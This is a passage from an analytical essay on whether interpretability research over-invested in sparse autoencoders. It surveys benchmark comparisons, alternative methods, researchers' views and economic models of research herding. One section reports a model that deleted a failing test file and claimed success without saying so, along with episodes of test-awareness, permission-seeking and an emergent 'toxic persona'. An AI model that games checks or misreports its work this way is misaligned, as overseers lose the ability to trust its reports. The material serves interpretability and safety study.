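Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether SAEs could separate GPT-2 Small's information about a city's country from its information about the city's continent. They copied latent values from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris, a test similar to the fact editing that Korznikov's team later measured. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still in Europe, and the score is the average accuracy on the two facts. In an early layer, the best of four public SAEs scored 73, and the other three scored between 43 and 59.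 Copying the values of ordinary neurons scored 71. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns from examples which directions to swap, scored 94.

The neurons' score of 71 is less impressive than it sounds, because the method copied 89% of the neurons to change the country, which comes close to replacing Paris with Tokyo. It got the country right 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time. Three of the four SAEs still scored lower. Some of the gap came from poor reconstruction. With one of these SAEs in place, the model named only 56% of the facts correctly, even before anything was copied. The test covered only 40 cities and one small model, so it is weak evidence about SAEs on modern models.

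An earlier comparison, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), went almost unnoticed in this debate. It set the same kind of task for several thousand cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. It trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama 2 7B and compared it with principal component analysis, a type of linear probe and DAS, among others. A new version of DAS did best. Readers had some reason to discount the result, since the SAE was small and DAS learned from examples of the task. Still, it was an early warning, first posted in February 2024, five months before the forum's SAE posts peaked. Kantamneni and colleagues cite *RAVEL* as a benchmark but not as a negative result, and *SAEBench* (2025) adopted its task a year later.

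The table gives a rough estimate of how early someone could have run the tests that later changed minds, based on when the models and tools became available.

| Study | What it compared | Published | Realistic earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanity Checks* | SAEs with the true directions, many of them rare, in artificial data | 2026 | early 2023 |
| Heap and colleagues | SAEs on trained and randomised models | January 2025 | autumn 2023 |
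| Wu and colleagues | SAE steering with prompting and simple directions | January 2025 | first half of 2024 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | SAE probes with ordinary probes | February 2025 | early 2024 |

The artificial-data test needed only Conjecture's December 2022 set-up with more directions and less even frequencies, but nobody published this harder version for about three years. That was the longest of the four delays and the hardest to excuse, because the experiment needs no large model.

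The test on randomised models was also possible in 2023, because Cunningham and colleagues had already scored latents on public Pythia models, which anyone could have randomised. But those models were small, and the problem appeared only in larger ones, so a quick check then would probably have missed it.

SAEs could have been tested at probing about a year earlier than they were. The competing methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, were years old. No public SAE for a capable model existed in late 2023, but *RAVEL* had trained its own on a 7-billion-parameter model by February 2024. The first SAEs were crude, but later designs barely improved on them at probing, so an early negative result would probably have held up, though nobody could have known that at the time.

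Some researchers had worked on baselines all along. In the discussion where Marks set out his objection, one recalled testing simple methods at MATS in 2023. The group had found that linear probes classify well but often rely on spurious correlations and steer badly, while difference in means works for both classification and steering. SAEs were "just being 'discovered'" in the same cohort, so the group did not include them in the comparison. The results appeared as one figure in a paper on another subject. In 2025, AxBench ranked the same methods similarly.

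### Alternatives that may have gone short

Researchers kept using linear probes, the alternative that most clearly outperformed SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 that used probes to study how models represent facts, detect safety-related properties and catch models that other researchers had trained to misbehave on cue. Probes have since become routine. Astral Codex Ten calls them a workhorse, and Smith and colleagues expect companies to use them for cheap monitoring of frontier models. Researchers neglected the comparison between probes and SAEs more than they neglected probes. Smith's team was surprised at how well probes detected harmful intent, which suggests that its members had underrated them, but it is only an inference that other researchers had too.

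Causal methods such as DAS also kept appearing. DAS learns a rotation of the activations so researchers can swap a few of the rotated coordinates and change one fact without disturbing the others. In GPT-2 Small, Chaudhary and Geiger found that it separated country from continent with about 95% accuracy in the first seven layers. Directions that separate the two therefore exist, so SAEs had plenty of room to improve on this task.

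DAS has weaknesses too. It needs examples that isolate the concept, and a powerful search can find a change that works for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and others in which the direction found combines two parts. One tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. Swapping values along the combined direction changes the answer through a route the model never uses on its own. Few groups seem to have worked on DAS and related methods, but it is again a guess whether SAEs drew people away from them.

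Weight decomposition offers the best evidence that SAEs displaced other work, because the same people worked on both. Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who both co-wrote Conjecture's first SAE report, designed two of the SAEs that Chaudhary and Geiger tested, and published the design in 2024. Sharkey's group later gave up on SAEs and switched to weight decomposition. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and services, lists two papers on the approach by Bushnaq and colleagues on its *Research* page. One, from June 2025, scales it up, and the other, from May 2026, applies it to a language model. The listings are not evidence that the method works better than SAEs, and no outside group has yet compared the two. The group might have started on weight decomposition a year sooner without SAEs, but its theoretical doubts about SAEs also led it to the method.

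The last alternative is a language model that puts another model's activations into words. Patchscopes showed in 2024 that a model can do this for its own activations without extra training. Developers train an activation verbalizer by feeding it activations from the model under study and rewarding it for correct statements about the context, such as the topic of the text or the content of a hidden instruction. Astral Codex Ten ranks verbalizers close to the state of the art, but points out that they are black boxes themselves and tend to guess when they lack the answer.

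Verbalizers are probably the idea most likely to have been neglected, since they proved useful soon after people put effort into them. But they depend on capable language models, which kept improving through 2024 and 2025, so they may not have worked as well earlier. Some also draw on SAEs. In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns activations into a description and another reconstructs the activations from it. An SAE is also trained to reconstruct activations, but it uses latents instead of sentences.

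### SAEs and their descendants in 2026

The most informative account of SAEs in practical use is the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its 2026 tests of the model. It describes using SAEs, probes and a verbalizer side by side, and one case shows how they compare. Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion.

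As the model deleted the file, a latent for knowingly breaking rules became active, along with others related to illegal or harmful acts. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to someone grading the work, although the model never mentioned grading in its text. The SAE showed no sign of this. Anthropic tended to believe the verbalizer and suspected that its SAEs were too small to have learned the concept. It had no independent way to check, and it did not test whether the model's apparent interest in grading affected its behavior.

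The company had a better control for a related question, whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The verbalizer found signs of this in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, most of them unspoken. It found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions inside the company. A verbalizer that reported them indiscriminately would not have produced that difference. A simple probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the verbalizer was not just reproducing the probe's results.

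SAEs were more useful in another part of the tests. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic studied episodes in which the model tried to get permissions it did not have, and found active latents for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure. Suppressing the latents for risk made the model more aggressive, apparently because recognising a risk had helped restrain it. The SAE was much more useful for suggesting what was going on than for fixing it.

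OpenAI used SAEs in a similar way in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving wrong advice in a single subject, can make it misbehave much more widely. Its researchers compared latents before and after such training and found one that seemed to represent a toxic persona. Steering with that latent could raise or lower the rate of misbehaviour. Nobody knew beforehand which concept to look for, and the evidence favours SAEs for this kind of task.

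Two more methods derived from sparse autoencoders are meant to show how a model's concepts depend on one another. Crosscoders, which Anthropic introduced in October 2024, learn one dictionary for several layers or models, so a researcher can see what two models share and where they differ. Attribution graphs link latents at one layer to latents at later layers, with a number on each link estimating how strongly the earlier latent should affect the later one. These graphs come closest to the original hope of reading a model's computation step by step.

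*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found a serious weakness in such graphs when they use TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents. Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest-scoring latents, and the top three scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If a change at an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2, the graph predicts that the second latent drops from 3 to 2.8. But the third latent now outranks the second, so the second drops to 0 and the third jumps from 0 to 2.9. The prediction is almost as far off as predicting no change.

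In five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next layer's SAE kept in 74–89% of cases. On the pair Li studied most closely, the graph's median error was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. A corrected graph that picks the top latents again cut this to 0.121. But it was worse than the original graph at predicting how the change affected the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, because the latents that enter or leave imply a bigger shift in the activations than actually occurs in the model. So part of the instability comes from the SAE's selection rule, not the model. Consistent with this, the problem nearly vanished in a pair of SAEs with the older ReLU design. Li worked alone and tested models of at most 160 million parameters, so the result is a reason to check graphs of large models by rerunning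 the model, but it doesn't prove that those graphs fail.

Google also kept building tools after DeepMind's team cut back its basic SAE research. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a 2025 release with SAEs and transcoders for every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Researchers are still applying SAEs as well. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them to recognise machine-written text. Labels are plentiful for this task, so a probe is the obvious alternative, but an SAE appeals because a person can inspect what the detector relies on.

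Biology may suit SAEs better, because scientists there often don't know which concepts a model has learned. Goodfire lists 2025 work on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and 2026 work on genetic variants and a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers. It also lists SAE-based detection of personal data for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own projects, but they show that customers and scientific partners were willing to try the tools. Independent teams would have to repeat the biological findings and compare the SAEs with simpler methods on the same data before anyone could credit the results to SAEs.

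### The field that did not converge

The boom used compute and labour, but what it displaced depends on what the same people would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The displaced labour could range from none, if nobody would have worked on an alternative, to all of the 36 to 240 person-years spent on SAEs up to 2025, if everyone would have.

Some of the effort spent on SAEs, but not all of it, seems to have come at the expense of other interpretability research. Sharkey's group and the DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had other interpretability projects to turn to afterwards. But many of the later authors are language researchers who took up SAEs for speech or retrieval, and they probably would not have worked on decomposing weights instead. If that share was between a fifth and a half, the loss would be between 7 and 120 person-years. That range is too wide to support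 a firm conclusion, and nothing in the record narrows it.

Timing is only weak evidence that the boom deprived other methods of resources. Weight decomposition and verbalizers did advance after researchers began leaving SAEs, but they would also have advanced then if they had needed better language models or the lessons of SAEs.

The delay in testing is easier to judge because it doesn't require guessing how anyone's career would have gone. The probing study had five authors, and at four months each it would have taken less than two person-years. Early in 2024, that would have been little work for a strong hint that SAEs were the wrong tool for detecting known concepts. The study would not have shown whether SAEs were good for discovery, or whether larger dictionaries would do better. It is also unclear whether people would have listened, given how little attention *RAVEL* got that February.

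## What participants and critics say about over-investment

Many people who worked on SAEs, or chose not to, have since said whether they think the field over-invested in them. Most had a rival method, a reputation or a team's plans at stake. Nearly all spoke after the weak results were public, when it was easy to believe that anyone could have foreseen them, so the few who took a position earlier are the most informative.

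### Warnings from before the weak results

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, who had written a twelve-part forum series on interpretability for engineers, gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might accomplish. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, appeared on 21 May, and Casper scored it the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). If he had given an item probability p, the paper earned 1 − p points for accomplishing it and lost p points for not doing so. The full list appears in a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

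| What the paper might contain | Probability | Did it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People judge whether the text that activates a latent looks coherent | 99% | yes | +0.01 |
| 2. Researchers turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | yes | +0.05 |
| 3. A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | yes | +0.20 |
| 4. Fine-tuning through an SAE that beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | no | −0.20 |
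| 5. A model running through its SAE loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | no | −0.20 |
| 6. Competitive removal of a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | no | −0.25 |
| 7. Repair of a fault absent from the SAE's training data | 5% | no | −0.05 |
| 8. Detection of anomalies, such as jailbreaks, from poor reconstruction | 15% | no | −0.15 |
| 9. Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE latents | 10% | no | −0.10 |
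| 10. Edits chosen in advance, not because a latent happened to suit them | 5% | no | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **3.74 expected** | **3** | **−0.74** |

Casper's own numbers give little support to his conclusion that the paper fell short of his expectations. He scored it by subtracting the number of things he expected it to do, 3.74, from the number it did, three, and the difference is small. If the ten items were independent, three was the most likely result, with a probability of about 25%.

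Casper's forecasts did well, with an average squared error of 0.02, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Some of the outcomes were easy to predict, since he noted that the first three items had already happened elsewhere in the literature. He also judged the results himself, and his judgments on items 3 and 6 are debatable. One commenter asked whether Anthropic's steering examples counted as a practical task. Casper answered that they satisfied item 3 but not items 6 or 10, because Anthropic had not started from a fixed set of edits or compared SAEs with other ways of making those edits. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard because an SAE needs so much computing before anyone can use it.

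Ten months before DeepMind's announcement, Casper had seen that the missing evidence was a comparison with other methods. However, most of his probabilities concerned what one company would include in one paper, and a company can leave out an experiment for many reasons. He made only a few predictions about how well SAEs would perform if tested. He doubted that removing harmful latents would be competitive with screening the training data, and said he wouldn't be surprised if fine-tuning through an SAE failed to beat LoRA.

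The Manifold question extended the list's time frame to a year. For a "yes", someone had to publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten items, including at least five of the seven harder ones, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025, but this adds little evidence because the market was small and its creator presumed the answer after briefly inviting objections.

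Casper also wondered whether "safety washing" (presenting research as safety work to win public credit) explained Anthropic's interpretability agenda better than practical safety did. He pointed to a policy memo claiming that recent advances had solved the problem of AI being a black box. Commenters replied that the memo came from a16z, a venture capital firm, and that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much remained unsolved. Casper called these points basically fair, but still thought that Anthropic's confident headline claims had contributed to the misunderstanding. His forecasts are not evidence about Anthropic's motives. He also had a stake of his own, since a weak paper supported what he had long been arguing.

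Another commenter defended Anthropic by pointing out that independent researchers could run the other experiments but not the one on a very large model. That is a reasonable division of labour, provided outsiders get SAEs to test. Google released some a few months later.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, wrote on Twitter on 5 August 2024 that the "rapid convergence around SAEs" seemed premature to him, because no record of empirical successes justified neglecting the other options. Potts had a competing interest, since his group develops causal methods such as DAS, and he later advised the lead researchers on AxBench. Casper had been slightly more positive that May, counting Marks's experiment on predicting professions as good early evidence.

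### The insiders who changed course

The best-known statement about over-investment comes from the March 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's team announced cuts to its basic SAE research. Smith and colleagues speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They reasoned that such a large investment had made most sense while SAEs might transform everything else researchers wanted to do with interpretability, which now looked less likely.

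To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose that in early 2024 SAEs had a 10% chance of transforming the field, worth 100, and a 50% chance of becoming a modest tool, worth 5. Their expected value was 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. If new evidence cuts the first chance to 1% and doesn't change the second, the value falls to 3.5. Someone who reasons this way can believe that the early enthusiasm was sensible, that SAEs are still useful, and that too many people now work on them. But the conclusion about the early period depends almost entirely on the 10%, which nobody had a good way to estimate. People who were excited about SAEs would probably have set it too high.

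Smith and colleagues also thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, researchers should not have had such trouble finding convincing cases where they beat simpler methods. This inference is fair if researchers had looked hard in the right places, but the team admitted it was unsure they had. The team's doubts about SAEs counted against its own past work, since it had published hundreds of them. However, it was also explaining its decision to change plans, and overcrowding would help justify that decision.

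Nanda went further in September 2025, when he told newcomers that the field was at the tail end of a "fad" of incremental SAE research. He described a fad as a line of work that is very popular for a year or so, makes some progress, runs into many limitations and then loses most of its researchers. His earlier examples included one of his own topics. He thought newcomers were especially at risk because they may catch up on published papers without realising that the people who wrote them have moved on.

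His criticism covered papers that made small improvements to SAE design, showed for the first time that SAEs could be applied to something, or picked a task just to see how SAEs would do. Some of these were papers he had worked on. He excluded attribution graphs, substantially different ways of learning dictionaries, and designs that target a known conceptual flaw, such as nested dictionaries. He still encouraged people to use SAEs as one tool among several, but he thought the area was "oversubscribed" and new work on it should meet a higher standard.

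Nanda wrote that the incremental work "made some sense" while SAEs might have been a game changer and each paper was teaching the field something. Three months later, in his December talk, he said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. Perhaps the field was learning how to train SAEs but learning little about whether they were useful. Even so, the two accounts differ on how quickly the work produced information about the method's value, which matters most for judging the boom.

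He knew his advice could start another fad. He and others tried to avoid this when they drew up a list of open problems for attribution graphs, and he told readers to treat his recommendations as nudges because he might be wrong. But he was still a prominent mentor telling newcomers which topics were fashionable and which were finished.

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, who led the study of 113 probing tasks, "really wanted SAEs to win" and described how this had nearly misled them. At one stage SAE probes seemed to win on very noisy datasets, but only because the team had taken the best score on the test data. When the team chose among methods using held-back data, as a user would have to, it could no longer reliably tell which method would do better. They also thought that only an SAE could expose flaws in a dataset, until Nanda suggested a quick check with ordinary probes, which to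 their surprise found the flaws too.

Their experience suggests that a boom can grow without anyone copying anyone else. A team that stops after its first promising comparison can honestly publish a positive result, and the next team reads several such results. Kantamneni and Engels accepted that good ideas can take years to succeed, and they encouraged people with an ambitious plan to continue. But they thought further work on SAEs in their current form needed successful applications to justify it.

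This testimony carries weight because it went against what the speakers had hoped for, though Nanda had a hand in all of it.

### Those with less to revise

Adrià Garriga-Alonso complains that people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should work on something else. He calls this an overcorrection. He thinks SAEs "kind of work now" and are the best attempt so far to separate the concepts a language model uses, and that finding those concepts is the only way to fully understand the model.

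He takes the good scores that Heap and colleagues got from random networks mainly as a sign that automatic descriptions are still poor, and he expects the descriptions to improve as the models that write them improve. He accepts that SAEs make many errors, and estimates that they explain only about 80% of the variation in activations. His proposals include choosing latents with the help of earlier tokens, using reinforcement learning to select them, and replacing the assumption that each concept is a direction.

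SAEs did not help Garriga-Alonso's own research, which used networks small enough to analyse by hand, and he says he avoided disappointment by ignoring the hype in 2024. He has an interest in the method's future, however, as a co-author of *SynthSAEBench*. His case for optimism rests on ideas he had not yet tested. It also leaves open whether too many people work on SAEs, since that can be true even of the best available method.

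Sam Marks, of Anthropic, said in the comments on the post by Smith and colleagues that he had little to revise in his views. He had long doubted that an exhaustive and precise account of a model would be much more useful than a vague one. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should already be useful.

Marks supported his claim that he had never believed the hype by quoting what he had written earlier. This included private messages to Nanda about looking for applications that need only a little insight into a model, and an April 2024 statement that a poor understanding of models might already be enough for some safety uses. Outsiders can't check the private messages, but Marks quoted them under a post that Nanda co-wrote, and Nanda could have objected. Marks also built his professions experiment on SAEs, so he had reason to defend them as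 a partial tool.

He learned from the exchange that more people than he had realised valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on accurately listing everything a model represents.

### The case against the whole approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, extend the charge of over-investment from SAEs to all of mechanistic interpretability. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't study by following each molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can follow perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, someone could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. They conclude that any explanation short enough to read must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous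 ones.

This is a strong argument against complete explanations, but a weaker one against explanations of a single behaviour. An investigator who wants to know why a model deleted a test file doesn't need a summary of everything else the model can do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list earlier work that attracted excitement and then disappointed, including images meant to show what a neuron detects and a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, that explained only part of one skill. They say that the returns have been roughly nonexistent and that the field should scale down. Their list contains only failures, so it can't establish a success rate. It also includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision, and many researchers would not call these mechanistic.

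Their preferred alternative is representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop it, so less money for mechanistic work could mean more for his own approach. Some evidence favours simple directions of this kind over SAEs, but prompting beat both at steering in AxBench.

The emailed version of the essay opened by saying that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability. The version published on the AI Frontiers website correctly says that the team had deprioritised SAEs. The error is small, but it equates one method with the whole field, and critics complained that SAE supporters tended to do the same.

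In a forum thread about the essay, *SAE vs. RepE*, one commenter took a narrower view, arguing that SAE research was still worthwhile if it tackled known defects or compared SAEs with strong baselines. Applying SAEs to another model or field without a baseline was less interesting, a distinction close to Nanda's. The commenter also examined a well-known Anthropic demonstration in which researchers replaced the concept of Texas with that of China inside a model. To make it work, the researchers multiplied the China latents by 8 and the Texas latents by −2. If the latents had separated the concepts cleanly, setting Texas to zero should have been enough.

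Potts answered the broader sceptics in August 2025 in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a draft for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic were organising. He argued that people should criticise particular claims instead of dismissing an entire area. He had seen neural networks and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to dominant, and he worried about steering people away from topics that later prove important. He answered the argument from complexity by saying that people build neural networks themselves and can inspect them fully, while biologists keep studying systems that are much less accessible.

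Potts also had a list of successes. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of explaining an image classifier to build a better one, and the discovery of a component that lets language models continue repeated patterns led to better designs for other kinds of model. His list barely conflicts with the one by Hendrycks and Hiscott, because they ask whether a technique gave reliable explanations, while he asks whether studying a network's insides helped someone to improve networks. He also counts informal analysis that its authors might never have called interpretability.

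Potts conceded a good deal on safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people found and fixed the problem by observing the model's behaviour and changing its training and instructions, without help from work on its internals. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests are no longer enough. He advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety". He wrote this before Anthropic described using SAEs in its 2026 safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

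### Complaints about how the community worked

Some critics focus less on the method than on the divide between research communities. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who come from the older tradition of interpretability in language research, traced this divide in their 2024 paper "Mechanistic?". They found that people used "mechanistic" in a technical sense, for causal claims or for any study of a model's internals, and in a cultural sense, for membership of a particular community. The paper is about history and vocabulary rather than investment in SAEs, but such a divide makes it easier for one community to miss criticism from the other.

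A commenter on LessWrong argued more bluntly that the failure of SAE latents was unsurprising to anyone who had read the older research on explaining models, and that the real puzzle was why it had taken so long for someone to say so. This is hindsight, with no dated prediction to support it, but part of it holds up. In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT found that a neuron could seem to respond to one clear pattern in one dataset and a different one in another. In May 2024 Casper, posting on the forum as scasper, criticised Anthropic's paper for leaving out that work.

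The older research therefore gave good reason to distrust readable descriptions, but much less reason to expect the result on harmful requests, which contradicted the DeepMind team's prediction.

Potts has said the most about the social side of the boom. In 2026 he recalled that from May 2024 to March 2025 many people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing, and that he often met junior researchers who could not conceive of another approach. He blamed Golden Gate Claude for the decisive rush to SAEs. He also recalled that negative evaluations carried little weight until influential insiders began to make them, and that attitudes then changed with an abruptness he called irrational.

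He was not neutral, since he had co-written *RAVEL*, the early comparison that attracted little notice. The forum's counts only partly support him, since SAE posts had doubled before Golden Gate Claude appeared and had been falling for months before DeepMind's announcement. The fall began around the time Nanda's own fellows first posted about probing, which fits the point about insiders but doesn't prove it.

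Potts sees shared benchmarks as a remedy, because a good score can get an unknown group attention it would not otherwise receive. Without benchmarks, he thinks popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to justify every assumption. Leading Anthropic researchers have argued that a young field needs room to explore without fixed measures, and Potts has some sympathy with that argument.

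### Facts and aims

Some of these disagreements are factual, and further work could settle them. Garriga-Alonso thinks that better engineering and descriptions will fix much of what is wrong with SAEs. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that the concepts people hope to find may not exist in the network in any tidy form. Smith and colleagues were less sure than either side. A new design that beat strong baselines would support Garriga-Alonso's view, and repeated failures of well-funded attempts would weaken it.

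Participants and critics also disagree about what it means when SAEs lose to another method. Marks says interpretability as a whole looks less valuable if the winning method ignores the model's internals, as searching the training data does. In his view, if the winner is a simple method that reads the internals, the result favors another form of interpretability over SAEs. Linear probes read the internals, so the result on harmful requests is better evidence against SAEs than against studying a model's internals. Hendrycks and Hiscott nevertheless use it in their case against the whole mechanistic approach.

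The remaining disputes are about what interpretability is for. Garriga-Alonso wants a full understanding of how language models think, and someone with that aim should tolerate years of poor practical results from the most promising route. Nanda and Casper want tools that make AI safer, so for them a method that keeps performing worse than methods that take fewer resources has had too much attention. Marks wants to supervise what a model is doing in cases where no dataset can isolate it, and few of the published comparisons tested that. Potts values scientific understanding and better models as well as safety, and for him the worst effect of the boom was that it narrowed the field.

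Two people could therefore agree on every experiment and still disagree about whether the field over-invested. None of the participants or critics says how many researchers worked on sparse autoencoders or how many should have. The closest anyone has come to a quantity is the DeepMind team's word "somewhat".

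## Theories of herding and of how researchers should divide their effort

Nobody who spoke about over-investment in SAEs said how many researchers should have worked on them. Economists and philosophers of science have built simple models that give such numbers. Some explain how sensible people can crowd onto a poor option, and others calculate how a community should divide its researchers between rival methods. The SAE boom fit some of these models' assumptions but not others.

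### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their private evidence and copy earlier choices. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) assume that people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person has one private signal that is right more often than wrong, and all signals are equally reliable. Everyone sees earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced decides by tossing a coin.

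Suppose people are choosing in turn whether to take up a new research method, and each person's own signal about its quality is right two times in three. Ann goes first and takes it up, so everyone knows her signal was favourable. Ben takes it up too, either because his signal was favourable or because his unfavourable signal cancelled Ann's and he tossed a coin. Carla sees two adoptions. The chance of that is 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/6) = 5/9 if the method is good and 1/3 × (1/3 + 1/3) = 2/9 if it is bad, so the odds are 5 to 2 in its favour. An unfavourable signal of her own would cut the odds to 5 to 4, which still favours the method. Carla therefore takes it up whatever her signal, and Dan learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him face the same odds she did.

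For a good method, the first two people start a correct cascade with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases their choices differ and cancel out, so Carla is in the same position as Ann was. The chance of ending up in the right cascade is therefore (5/9)/(7/9) = 5/7, or about 0.71, however many people follow. Ann alone would be right with probability 0.67, so the crowd is right only slightly more often than one person. If 100 people had pooled their signals and gone with the majority, they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

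Banerjee (1992) independently reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and illustrated it with two neighbouring restaurants. Diners start out very slightly in favour of restaurant A. Of 100 diners, 99 have private signals that B is better, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first, and everybody ends up at A. Copying serves each diner well enough, but it hides her information from everyone behind her. Banerjee shows that a large enough group can do better if its first members must choose without seeing the others' choices.

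Prestige makes the problem worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person is even slightly better informed than the others, the next person copies her and everyone follows. The whole crowd then relies on one signal, and the chance of being right in the example falls from 0.71 to barely more than 0.67. They expect scientific theories to spread in a similar way. Few physicists can check the evidence for every major theory, so acceptance is likely to depend on the reputation of a theory's early supporters.

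Cascades are also easy to break, because the choices of thousands of people may reflect no more information than those of the first two. One unfavourable public result, as reliable as a single private signal, would cut the odds in the method's favour from 5:2 to 5:4. The next person with an unfavourable signal would then reject the method, and choices would reveal new information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when signals are right three times in four, the chance of the right cascade is 0.81 without public results. It rises to 0.86 with an average of one public result per 1,000 people, and to 0.98 with ten.

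The early SAE boom had some of these features. Quality was hard to measure, people arrived over many months, and a company with a strong reputation was among the first. But researchers could see far more than each other's choices, because they could read the papers, inspect the latents online and run the code. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can see earlier signals as well as earlier choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence eventually changes behaviour. Many researchers also relied on the same few papers, but that isn't a cascade, because it doesn't require anyone to ignore their own evidence.

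The boom was also less fragile than a cascade should be. *RAVEL* reported a weak result for SAEs in February 2024, but the number of forum posts kept rising for five months. Perhaps few people noticed the result, or perhaps they had other reasons to work on SAEs that it did not affect, such as a mentor's interest and convenient tools. The best evidence of a cascade would be dated private notes or unpublished experiments from 2023 and 2024 by people who doubted the method but took it up because others had. Interviews today would be a poor substitute, since most people now remember having had doubts.

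### Protecting a reputation

People in a cascade want to choose correctly, but Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, considered managers who mainly want to look competent. They found that these managers may imitate other managers and ignore substantial private information, which is rational for the managers but inefficient for society.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a published comment on that paper, set out the model in detail. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart, with an informative signal, or dumb, with a purely noisy one, and neither knows which type they are. Employers see the decisions and the outcome, then judge how likely each manager is to be smart, which is all the managers care about.

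The same logic can apply to two laboratory heads, Ruth and Omar, deciding whether to back a method. Suppose half of all laboratory heads have good judgement and get signals that are right 90% of the time, while the others' signals are right half the time, so that signals are right 70% of the time on average. Everybody initially gives the method a 60% chance of working. Ruth gets a favourable signal, raises her estimate to 78% and backs the method. An unfavourable signal would have lowered her estimate to 39%, so others can tell from her decision which signal she had.

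Omar's signal is unfavourable, which cancels Ruth's and returns his estimate to 60%. Employers who took his decision at face value would put the chance that he has good judgement at 64% if his apparent signal matched the outcome and at 17% if it didn't. He therefore gains by pretending that his signal was favourable. Employers can work this out, so they learn nothing from his decision, and he backs the method whatever he privately thinks. If success gains 1 and failure loses 2, backing a method with a 60% chance of success loses 0.2 on average, so his institution would be better off if he declined.

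Scharfstein and Stein thought such herding required smart managers to make correlated errors. Smart managers would then tend to agree even when they were wrong, so a manager who disagreed with his predecessor would look less competent. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this correlation is necessary only in a special case of the model, where a manager learns nothing about his own ability from his signal. Herding usually occurs without it, as in Omar's case, and correlation makes it stronger. Prominent interpretability researchers read the same papers and talked to one another, so their errors probably were correlated.

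Evaluators may also have preferences. In Akerlof and Michaillat's *Beetles* (2017), a false belief can survive in a profession because people who have already won promotion somewhat favour candidates who share their beliefs. The main application is to tenure, where this bias may keep a field from settling on the true theory, even if no candidate imitates anyone.

New SAE researchers had evaluators to think about, since mentors chose the fellows and fellows worried about their publication records. But the model's evaluators compare a decision with its outcome, whereas fellows published their papers long before anyone knew whether SAEs would prove useful. The fellows and mentors who published the negative probing results also gained attention for them, so disagreeing with the crowd could help a researcher's reputation in this field, at least by early 2025. That may not have been true a year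 earlier. Applications to mentorship programmes could be used to check whether equally strong candidates were less likely to get a place if they proposed something other than SAEs, and private messages to check whether those who chose SAEs had expected this.

### Splitting a field between two methods

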